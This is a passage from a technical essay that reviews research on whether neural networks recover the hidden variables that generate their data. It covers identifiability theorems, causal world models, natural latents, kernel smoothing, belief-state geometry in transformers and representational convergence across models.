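A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers changes with only one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position. Many researchers hoped that networks could learn such representations from unlabelled images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on every old one. The original set and each alternative generate exactly the same images,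 so a method that uses only images must fail to disentangle at least one of the two.

They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and toy cars. They ran every setting from 50 random starting points and scored the results against the known factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They could not find a reliable way to pick out the good models without using the true factors. Settings that had scored well on one data set and measure, when tried on another data set and measure, produced a model at least as good as a randomly chosen one only 54.9% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the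 measures sometimes give conflicting results about which representations are disentangled.

Networks may still find the true factors, but the theorem shows that their success must depend partly on inductive biases that suit the way the world produced the images. Kaufmann could reply that real networks have such biases, but then the structure of the data alone would not explain their success.

### What a learner can recover with more information

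Most real data come with extra information, such as the time of a video frame or the caption of a photograph. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that this information can be enough to recover the hidden variables. They assume that the hidden variables are independent once we know the extra information, that their distributions belong to a standard family and change sufficiently as the extra information changes, and that different hidden values never produce the same noise-free measurements. A model that fits the data perfectly then recovers the variables up to simple transformations. In many cases, the recovered variables can differ from the true ones only in their order and in a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

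In the test-score example, suppose we know which school each pupil attends, and that in one school quantitative ability has variance 2 and verbal ability has variance 0.5. The original abilities are still uncorrelated there, but general ability and verbal tilt have a covariance of (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75. A learner that looks for factors uncorrelated in every school can therefore reject the rotated pair, even though that pair fits the pooled data perfectly.

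Contrastive learning gets its extra information from pairs. Engineers train a network to give similar representations to two versions of one image, such as two crops of a photograph, and different representations to unrelated images. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proved that under certain assumptions this training recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. The main theorem assumes that the hidden variables are spread evenly over a sphere, that different hidden values produce different images, and that the hidden values of the second version scatter around those of the first equally in all directions.

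The proof has three steps. First, with unlimited unrelated images for comparison, the training loss measures how well the network predicts which hidden values tend to occur together in pairs. Second, a network that minimises this loss must reproduce the distances between hidden values. Third, two arrangements of points on a sphere with all the same distances can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the network recovers the hidden values up to that difference.

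Real pairs don't scatter equally in all directions, since cropping a photograph may change an object's position much more than its shape. But Zimmermann and colleagues found in experiments that networks recovered the variables even when the data seriously violated the theory's assumptions.

For language models, the most relevant result comes from Roeder and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Many models turn an input x into a list of numbers f(x), store another list g(y) for each possible output y, and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. Next-word predictors work in this way. For any output y and a fixed reference output y₀,

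log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Two models that make identical predictions have the same left-hand side. If f(x) contains M numbers, then M suitably different outputs give M linear equations, which are enough to solve for f(x). Each model's representation is therefore a linear function of the same log-probabilities, so the two representations are linear functions of each other. Enough suitably different outputs are easy to find. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 possible outputs and far fewer numbers in f(x).

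This supports Kaufmann less than it may seem to. The derivation shows only that a model's last layer is a linear recoding of its own predictions, and it doesn't cover earlier layers. It also compares two trained models with each other, rather than with the variables that produced the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) set out to make that second comparison in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*.

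Reizinger and colleagues proved that an ordinary classifier can recover the true variables up to a linear map. They assume that each class has a centre on a sphere of hidden values, that its members scatter evenly around this centre, and that there are many classes and they are well spread out. The labels don't have to mean anything to people, and the theorem still holds if every training image has its own label.

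In simulations with five hidden variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the network's representation recovered the variables with an R² of 0.998. The R² fell to 0.82 with 20 variables, and to 0.66 when the members of each class were packed tightly around its centre. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the object in artificial images and tested whether a linear probe could predict other properties from the representation. In one set of images, the correlation between an object's predicted and true size was 0.21 when the probe used raw pixels and 0.99 when it used the network's representation. On a set of real photographs, the correlation for one coordinate of the object's position rose only from 0.44 to 0.71.

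Probing is the weakest of the tests of whether a network has found the same variables, but the size result is still striking because nobody trained the network to report size. The theorem is harder to apply to language because it would require all the contexts that precede a given word to cluster around one point, and the contexts that precede "the" have little in common.

### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

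All these guarantees assume that training reaches a perfect optimum or that two models make identical predictions, but real training only comes close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models from the family Roeder and colleagues studied can make arbitrarily similar predictions even when no linear map relates their representations.

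Nielsen and colleagues start with a classifier that places the inputs for each label near that label's own vector. They construct a second classifier by swapping the positions of the labels and moving the inputs with them. Each input is still closest to its own label's vector, so both models give the same top answer and differ only in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Lengthening the label vectors makes these probabilities smaller. When they increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of predictions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the best-matched directions of the two representations stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

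Something similar happened in networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, which represented each photograph with only two numbers. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is a weaker example than the simulation because the two networks performed about equally well without making nearly the same predictions. The divergence between their predictions was about 1.1.

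Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter measure of how far two models' predictions differ, and proved that models close enough on this measure must have similar representations. The measure compares log-probabilities, so it gives weight even to answers that both models assign very low probability. In simple artificial tasks, wider networks were closer to each other on this measure and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues similarly found that representations come closer to a linear match as models and data sets grow. The theorem therefore leaves open whether large networks have similar representations in practice, and researchers have to measure this directly.

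### When a learner must know causes

The hidden variables discussed so far only had to describe the data. Kaufmann treats knowledge of causes as a separate and harder matter, but good performance sometimes requires it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision. The value of the outcome depends on both the decision and the state of the environment. Somebody then changes the environment by fixing a variable, shifting it or applying some other rule to it. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain.

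Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all such tasks, an agent's decisions determine the true causal model if the agent decides optimally after every change of this kind and every random mixture of these changes. The model includes the causal links between variables the agent never observes, as long as those variables affect the value of its decision. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, and when the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such change.

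The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor must treat everyone in a group or no one, and the treatment has an average benefit of 3 for patients from one ward and an average harm of 1 for patients from another. Treating the group becomes the better choice when more than a quarter of the patients come from the first ward, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. An observer who sees the doctor switch at a quarter can infer that the benefit is three times the harm. By varying the mixture over many changes to the environment, the observer can work out the rest of the causal model.

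Tests on familiar data include none of these changes. Suppose that the severity of a disease and the strength of a symptom follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.6. The best forecast of severity is 0.6 times the symptom, whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the two causal models fit such data equally well. Now suppose a painkiller lowers every patient's symptom to −2. Average severity stays at 0 if the disease causes the symptom, but falls to −1.2 if the symptom causes the disease. The old rule gives a forecast of −1.2 in either case. A predictor that has learned only this rule makes the best possible forecasts for untreated patients but may be badly wrong for treated ones, and no score on untreated patients would show whether it is.

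The theorem therefore doesn't show that a language model or an image classifier has learned a causal model just because it does well on inputs like its training data. Richens and Everitt add that rewarding an agent for coping with change doesn't ensure that it can learn to do so. If its training data don't determine the causal model, it can't learn that model and will fail after some changes. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up on agents that pursue goals over many steps, shows that an optimal agent whose goals cover only its next step need not learn how its actions change the state of the world.

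The theorem implies that an observer could reconstruct the causal model from a robust agent's decisions, but not that a particular part of the agent's network stands for each cause. The theorem could still hold for an agent whose network failed the intervention tests for such a representation.

### Natural latents

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a conjecture close to Kaufmann's view, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many different kinds of mind learning in the same environment will tend to form the same high-level concepts. One reason to take it seriously is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. To do this, they must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to in much the same way as the adults around them.

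Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept is certain to translate. Alice and Bob agree in all their predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent by two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
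- Redundancy: we can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent over two well-separated regions. We can estimate it precisely from either region, and once we know it, also knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region barely helps us predict those in the other.

Suppose Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can then be sure of computing hers from his, whichever such variable he uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If it is, X₁ and X₂ each determine its value, so they share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it determines the value of Alice's variable too. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's variable must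 then be computable from X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, so her variable satisfies redundancy. If both agents use natural latents, each can compute the other's from their own.

The result also holds approximately. In the worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about which side was more common.

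But the translation can be any function, however complicated. In the test-score example, suppose we split a hundred tests into two halves, and either half is enough to estimate both abilities closely. Then quantitative and verbal ability together are approximately a natural latent, and so are general ability and verbal tilt, because each pair determines the other. The theorem guarantees that the agents share information about the pupils, but not that they divide it into the same variables. By the same standard, the two CIFAR-10 networks could share the category "truck" but differ in which other things they represent as similar to trucks. Kaufmann's phrase "or equivalent ones" might allow for this, but if so, his claim is weaker than the claim that networks divide the world into the same variables as people do.

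It is unclear how often real data meet the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist, and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. They didn't test the conditions on real data, and their examples are gases, dice, coins and random processes with a slowly changing component. Exact natural latents exist only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared quantity with certainty and have nothing else in common. Two normally distributed test scores with a correlation of 0.54 don't meet this requirement, because neither score determines anything about the other with certainty.

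Large samples and repeated measurements come closer, because each half of the data can be enough to determine the same quantity. Each half of a novel probably reveals its language and genre, so these are good candidates for concepts that any reader would form. But the halves also share a plot, and the second half may depend on earlier events that a reader couldn't reconstruct from that half alone. A variable that captures everything the halves have in common must include those events, so it doesn't meet the redundancy condition.

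## Could prediction succeed by averaging over similar cases?

If the training data contain cases much like the new one, a learner might predict well by averaging their outcomes, without finding any hidden variables. DeLong explains language models this way, and if averaging is enough, Kaufmann's explanation is unnecessary.

The standard method is kernel smoothing, which Nadaraya and Watson invented independently in 1964. A kernel K(u, v) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Given known inputs xᵢ with outcomes yᵢ, the estimate for a new input x is

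Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) / Σ K(xᵢ, x).

Suppose we know three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 9), and use a Gaussian kernel of width 1, exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. To estimate the outcome at 2, we calculate these weights:

| Known point | Distance from 2 | Kernel | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0.135 | 10% |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.607 | 45% |
| (3, 9) | 1 | 0.607 | 45% |

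The estimate is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 9, or about 4.5. If the points come from the curve y = x², the true value at x = 2 is 4, so the method comes close without using the rule. At x = 10, the true value is 100, but almost all the weight falls on the nearest point and the estimate is 9. The method cannot get close to 100 because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the outcomes it averages.

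### Smoothing inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. In attention, it multiplies the current token's list by one learned matrix and the lists of the tokens so far by another. It takes the dot product of the result from the first matrix with each result from the second, and uses the exponentials of these products as weights to average further lists computed from the same tokens. Shalizi's notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* show that this is the formula above with the kernel K(u, v) = exp(w₁u · w₂v), where w₁ and w₂ are the learned matrices. He credits Tsai and colleagues with first publishing the result, in 2019. He doesn't think it makes language models less impressive, because able people worked on kernel methods for years without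 achieving anything similar.

Attention averages over the tokens in the prompt, whereas DeLong describes an average over training sequences, which the network no longer has. Pedro Domingos links the network's predictions to its training data in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training examples. An adjustment for one example also shifts the prediction for every other input, and the shift is larger when the two predictions depend on the weights in similar ways. Added up over training, these shifts make the final prediction approximately equal to a starting value plus a weighted sum over the training examples, with more weight on similar examples. Domingos contrasts this with the usual view that deep learning discovers representations.

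### Direct fit

In *Direct-fit to nature* (2020), the neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argue that both brains and artificial networks succeed by interpolating between densely sampled examples. They trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range as accurately as the true formula, but failed on inputs from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15. A second network, trained to continue waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, succeeded at new frequencies in that range but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6 cycles per second.

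Hasson and colleagues then changed the data so that the curve followed the sine wave only between −5 and 5 and wandered at random beyond that. After training on 30,000 points from the whole range, the network predicted new points throughout it. Extending the sine rule beyond the middle would have given badly wrong predictions. They argue that real life is more like this second curve, and that with enough data almost every new case lies between known ones.

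Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which can recognise people who were not in its training data. They argue that it would do worse on East Asian faces if it had been trained only on Western ones. Yet FaceNet turns 145,200 pixel values into 128 numbers, and Hasson and colleagues say that learning is easier when the relevant data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Direct fit is therefore compatible with the compression claim, but it conflicts with the shared-variables claim, because they deny that networks or brains need a handful of features that people can interpret. If they are right about brains, a network could have the same representations as a human brain without using the variables found in textbooks.

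### The two cultures of statistics

Statisticians had a similar argument before deep learning. In 2001, Leo Breiman distinguished statisticians who assume a particular model of how the data arose from those who treat the "data mechanism as unknown" and look for whatever predicts best. As *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recounts, Bradley Efron replied that this looked like an argument against "parsimony and scientific insight", but later conceded that Breiman had been more prescient. The post also gives an older example, which shows that a model can predict well with the wrong variables. Ptolemy's model, with the planets circling the earth on adjustable epicycles, predicted their positions better than Copernicus's first model, which had the sun in the right place.

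Gelman, in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, agrees with Breiman that flexible predictive methods are valuable but thinks Breiman misunderstood Bayesian methods. A Bayesian model can contain many latent variables and still be only a tool for prediction. Its assumptions stop it from fitting noise, and nobody has to believe that the model is true. This is also relevant to the first half of Kaufmann's argument, because a statistical model may work for the same reason as a black box, in which case its success doesn't show that its variables exist.

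In 2008, Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, went much further than Breiman and argued that scientists with enough data could look for correlations and do without theory. Shalizi replied in a blog post, *Chris Anderson* (2008), quoting the machine-learning researcher Fernando Pereira. Pereira argued that any finite data set contains countless patterns, most of them coincidences, so a learner needs constraints on which ones to take seriously. Without constraints from scientific theory, he wrote, "all that number crunching will just memorize the experimental data". Shalizi added that particle physicists seem to need theory more because their data sets are enormous.

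Pereira was right that learners need constraints, but those constraints don't all have to come from a theory of the subject. In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that neural networks would fail at hard perceptual tasks unless people built in the important features by hand. They were wrong, and transformers have even less built in than the image networks that first succeeded. Training supplies much of the information a network needs about which cases are alike.

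### What makes two cases similar?

The main reply to the smoothing explanation is that averaging works only if the kernel treats the right cases as similar, and in a neural network, training produces the kernel. We still have to explain what the network has learned about similarity.

Smoothing the sine wave fails beyond the last known point if we compare inputs by their distance along the axis. But if the known points cover at least one full cycle, we can compare inputs by their position within the cycle instead. Smoothing then works at any distance, because every new input has close neighbours. The prediction is still an average over similar cases, but the measure of similarity uses the hidden variable, the phase of the wave.

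The same reply applies to Domingos's result. Suppose we fit y = ax² to the three points from the first example by gradient descent, starting from a = 0. In his sense, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ is x²x′². The prediction at x = 10 is a weighted sum to which (3, 9) contributes about 98.8, (1, 1) about 1.2 and (0, 0) nothing, for a total of exactly 100. It can exceed 9 because it is a sum rather than an average. This model is a kernel machine, and it has also found the law. So showing that a network is a kernel machine doesn't show that it has failed to discover the variables behind the data.

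Shalizi notes that Khandelwal and colleagues improved a language model in 2020 by letting it look up the nearest neighbours of the current context in its training data. He considers this suggestive evidence that such models retrieve and recombine text. But the system found neighbours using the network's own internal representations, so its success also depended on which contexts those representations placed close together.

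A comparison with data compression shows how much the learned kernel may contribute. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm, the basis of programs such as gzip, reads a sequence and builds a dictionary, adding at each step the shortest string not yet in it. It therefore divides ABABABA into A, B, AB and ABA. Any such code can also be used for prediction, because giving a string a 3-bit code amounts to giving it a probability of 1/8. For any source whose statistics are stable over time (strictly, any stationary and ergodic source), Lempel–Ziv eventually compresses as well as any method can. It does not use meanings or grammar, and it can reuse a passage only where exactly the same string recurs.

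Shalizi wants someone to give Lempel–Ziv as much memory as a large language model, train it on the same text and put it in a chatbot. He expects it to match the network's average accuracy at predicting text, though he says even the whole web may be too little data for the guarantee to apply. The closest test he knows of, by Delétang and colleagues in 2023, used ordinary gzip, which has far less memory. A good chatbot from the full experiment would be strong evidence against Kaufmann. If the chatbot were bad, the network's advantage would have to come from how it generalises between contexts that don't match word for word.

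### A process that needs one bit of memory

Researchers can more easily find out what a network has learned when they know which hidden states produced the data. Shalizi's favourite example is the "even process", which has two states. In state A, a coin toss determines whether the process emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in runs of even length, and the sequence 010 never occurs.

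Once a 0 has appeared, one bit of memory is enough to predict this process as well as possible. The bit records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1, and if it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely. A predictor that uses only the last ten symbols does slightly worse. About 3% of the time all ten are 1s, so the number since the last 0 could be odd or even. The best forecast from those ten symbols is then a two-thirds chance of another 1, though the true chance is either one half or one. With twenty symbols this happens about 0.1% of the time, but no fixed length removes the problem.

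Language models have a maximum context length, so Shalizi argues that they can only approximate such a process, adding special rules for longer and longer contexts as they get more data. But a transformer doesn't have to store a rule for each context. If its window contains a 0, it could work out whether the number of 1s since then is odd or even. It might instead combine many partial rules, as some language models do in arithmetic, and its predictions alone may not show which method it uses.

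There is a theoretical reason to expect more than a list of rules. Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in 2001 that a predictor gives the right probabilities arbitrarily far ahead if it gives the right probabilities for the next symbol and can update its state using only the old state and the latest symbol. The smallest predictor of this kind reveals much about the structure of the process. But a transformer calculates its predictions from the whole context instead of updating a single state, so researchers have to look inside it to see what it does.

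### Reading beliefs off a transformer

An ideal observer who knows the rules of a process, but not its current state, assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities with Bayes's rule after every symbol. Researchers call these probabilities, taken together, a belief state. In the even process, the observer starts with a probability of 2/3 for A, since the process spends two-thirds of its time there. If the first symbol is a 1, the probability falls to 1/2, and a second 1 returns it to 2/3. Once a 0 appears, the observer knows the current state with certainty and can work out every later state from the symbols that follow.

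Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. The first process they studied has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the cases and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

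This result is less surprising than it looks in the pictures, because a network's last layer is a linear recoding of its own predictions, as Roeder and colleagues showed, and in this process different beliefs give different predictions for the next symbol. The second process is a better test because many of its 36 possible belief states give identical predictions for the next symbol. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when they differ, and repeats. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that are useful only for predicting later symbols. Shai and colleagues could read these beliefs only by combining all the layers, and they didn't test whether the network used them.

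Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer calculates the beliefs, which it does partly by smoothing. Attention starts with the belief of an observer who has seen nothing and adds a separate correction for each symbol so far. In one case, a symbol's influence shrank by a factor of 0.55 with each step into the past, as the theory predicted from the process's transition probabilities. The sum only approximates Bayes's rule because it leaves out interactions between symbols, but the next part of the network brings the result close to the correct belief. When they changed the process so that a symbol's influence reversed direction at each step, a network with one attention unit did worse, because attention weights can't be negative. With a second unit, the network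 found the solution the theory predicted.

So a network can smooth and track hidden states at the same time. DeLong's description and Kaufmann's are compatible here because DeLong describes an operation and Kaufmann describes what the network calculates with it.

Probing results like these still need controls. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained transformers on processes with four hidden states. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the state, a probe recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.93. But a probe on an untrained transformer did almost as well, and one that used only the last four symbols did slightly better, so the probe may be calculating the beliefs itself.

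That study's interventions are more informative. Replacing a network's internal numbers with the average for a chosen hidden state moved its output towards what that state would produce. The divergence from the correct output fell from 0.785 to 0.323 when the symbols gave clear evidence, while using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. When the symbols gave very little evidence, the effect was no longer specific to the chosen state.

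### Similarity by role

If a network only averages over cases that look alike, it should fail when the new case shares no symbols with the relevant old ones. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested this with 45 very small transformers. Their data came from three contexts, each with its own symbols. In every context, a cause with two possible values influenced two effects, and the network saw symbols for the cause and both effects in random order. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 on the cause, two that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out.

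In one context, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the networks to predict the cause from both effects. The networks could learn how to combine two effects only from the other contexts, which used entirely different symbols. They made larger errors on the withheld cases than elsewhere, but did far better than chance. When Mohammadpour and Franke altered a network's internal estimate of the cause, its later predictions changed as Bayes's rule implies. Across contexts, the representations of the symbols also shared one direction for the value of a variable and another that separated causes from effects. The networks represented symbols similarly if they played the same causal role, which is a hidden variable in Kaufmann's sense.

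Networks also seem biased toward descriptions with few dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences of symbols, each combining the outputs of five independent hidden processes. There were 432 possible symbols, and nothing indicated that a symbol had parts. Tracking the combined state takes 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal numbers, and the processes occupied nearly separate directions. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking inaccurate, networks still found the 10-dimensional description first and expanded it later if the noise was strong. This supports the compression claim, and the inductive bias could help networks recover the true factors, at least when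 the factors are close to independent.

But the best variables for prediction need not be the ones that produced the data. Infinitely many sets of hidden states can generate the same sequences, and in 2024 Shai and colleagues expected networks to track the smallest set. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks trained on ordinary computers found even smaller descriptions. For some processes, these use the mathematics of quantum states to describe the relevant beliefs in far fewer dimensions than any list of ordinary hidden states would need. A scientist who knew the states that generated the data might not recognise them in such a network. This is good evidence for the compression claim, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the shared-variables claim.

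Such tests are harder to run on language because nobody knows its hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its internal numbers in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, moving between neighbouring directions. A smaller transformer trained on the text tracked the ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. It identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A network trained on text where the direction jumped at random still reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the score came from recognising each direction's effect on the text, and only a little from learning the ring. Even so, the first network's representations of the eight directions fitted the true ring order better than any of the 2,519 alternatives.

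Studies of ordinary language models have so far covered narrower tasks. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that models without special training represent the mean and spread of a series of numbers on curved surfaces, but it tested only numerical data. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that inserting a new belief into a specially trained model changed its recommendations in the direction the belief implied, while inserting random numbers barely affected them. In the model's upper layers, however, changing the belief no longer affected the answer, even though a probe could still read the belief there.

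## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representation?

Two networks can predict about equally well and still represent their inputs differently. The theorems don't settle how often this happens in large networks, so researchers have measured it. Kaufmann relies on the account of the results in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which conjectures that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". On this view, a photograph and a sentence can be two projections of the same event, and a network that learns enough from either kind of data will come to represent the event itself. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects.

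The comparison between a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text matters most, because shared quirks in the data are a less obvious explanation for any agreement between them. Two networks trained on the same photographs might agree only because they both learned the quirks of that collection.

### Comparing neighbours

We can't compare two networks number by number. The third number in one network's list need have nothing to do with the third number in the other's, and the lists may differ in length. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network represents as alike. If f(x) is a network's list of numbers for the input x, the similarity of two inputs is

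K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ).

They call K the network's kernel. To compare a vision network with a language model, they take captioned pictures, compute the vision network's kernel from the pictures and the language model's kernel from the captions, and measure how well the two agree.

Their main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, we find its k nearest neighbours in each network, count how many neighbours the two lists share, and divide by k. The score is the average over all items. Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and k = 2:

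| Item | Nearest two by picture | Nearest two by caption | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, sofa | dog, wolf | 0.5 |
| Sofa | chair, cat | chair, cat | 1 |
| Chair | sofa, dog | sofa, cat | 0.5 |

The score is 4/5 = 0.8, but it is high partly because there are so few items. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items, which here is 2/4 = 0.5. There is also only one other piece of furniture, so the sofa's second neighbour has to be an animal in both networks. With about a thousand items and ten neighbours, chance agreement falls to 0.01.

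Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different designs, training data and training tasks, using 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more similar neighbours, while weak networks differed from both the strong ones and each other. They then compared language models from three families with several kinds of vision network, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

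The tracking claim predicts roughly this pattern, although the models are compared with another network rather than with a set of human variables. The models also differ in size and training, which could explain both trends.

The highest score between a vision network and a language network was only 0.16, meaning that the two shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also report that centred kernel alignment (CKA), a stricter measure that compares the similarities of all pairs of items, had shown only a very weak trend, even among vision networks. They preferred to compare neighbours because the exact distance between very different items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

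### Three pressures toward agreement

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks should converge. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. In the earlier example, a network needs to represent only one of a pupil's abilities to predict the arithmetic score, but it needs both to predict a hundred tests. Second, if there is a best representation, large networks can get close to it, while small ones are limited to approximations that may differ from each other. Third, a large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple fits, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that this bias gets stronger as networks grow.

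More tasks can't remove every ambiguity, because rotated abilities would predict any number of such tests equally well. More capacity doesn't help either if several representations are equally good. A preference for simplicity might favor one of them, but the one that is simplest for a network to compute may not be the one a psychologist would find simplest.

Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that do many tasks. A network built only to keep a car in its lane might do better with shortcuts that are "detached from reality". Kaufmann's sentence is about brute-force machine learning in general, so even if the hypothesis were true, it would support only part of his claim.

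### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange the same meanings in the same shape, we should be able to match the shapes without being told which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) with text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one list of numbers. They took a million passages embedded by one model and a million embedded by another, with no passage embedded by both.

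The program vec2vec learns to convert both kinds of embedding into a common form and back. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the second network misclassifies. Translating an embedding into the other model's form and back must also reproduce the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between passages.

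To test it, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the nearest genuine embedding in the target model belonged to the same passage. Three of their five main models were versions of the same older network, BERT, and their embeddings matched 99–100% of the time with no translation at all. The informative cases are therefore pairs of models built on different base networks, where untranslated embeddings practically never matched:

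| Test | Candidates | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from the training source | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The results on familiar text are strong. But in half of the 14 translations of medical records between different base networks, the first choice was right at most 12% of the time. That is far above chance, but far below what we would expect if the networks shared a universal geometry.

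The translation may also be simpler than vec2vec's method implies. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) replaced the adversarial training with a nearly rigid rotation. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters, pairs clusters across the two models by comparing the similarities among clusters within each model, then fits a rotation to the pairs and refines it. It matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 passages instead of two million. Because a rotation preserves every distance, this is evidence that the embeddings match more closely than shared neighbours alone would show.

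This evidence covers only a narrow case, though. Both sets of passages came from the same source, so they covered the same topics in the same proportions, and clusters in one set had counterparts in the other. Jha and colleagues state their conjecture only for networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. Their results show that different text models learn similar representations, but provide much less evidence about whether text and vision models do.

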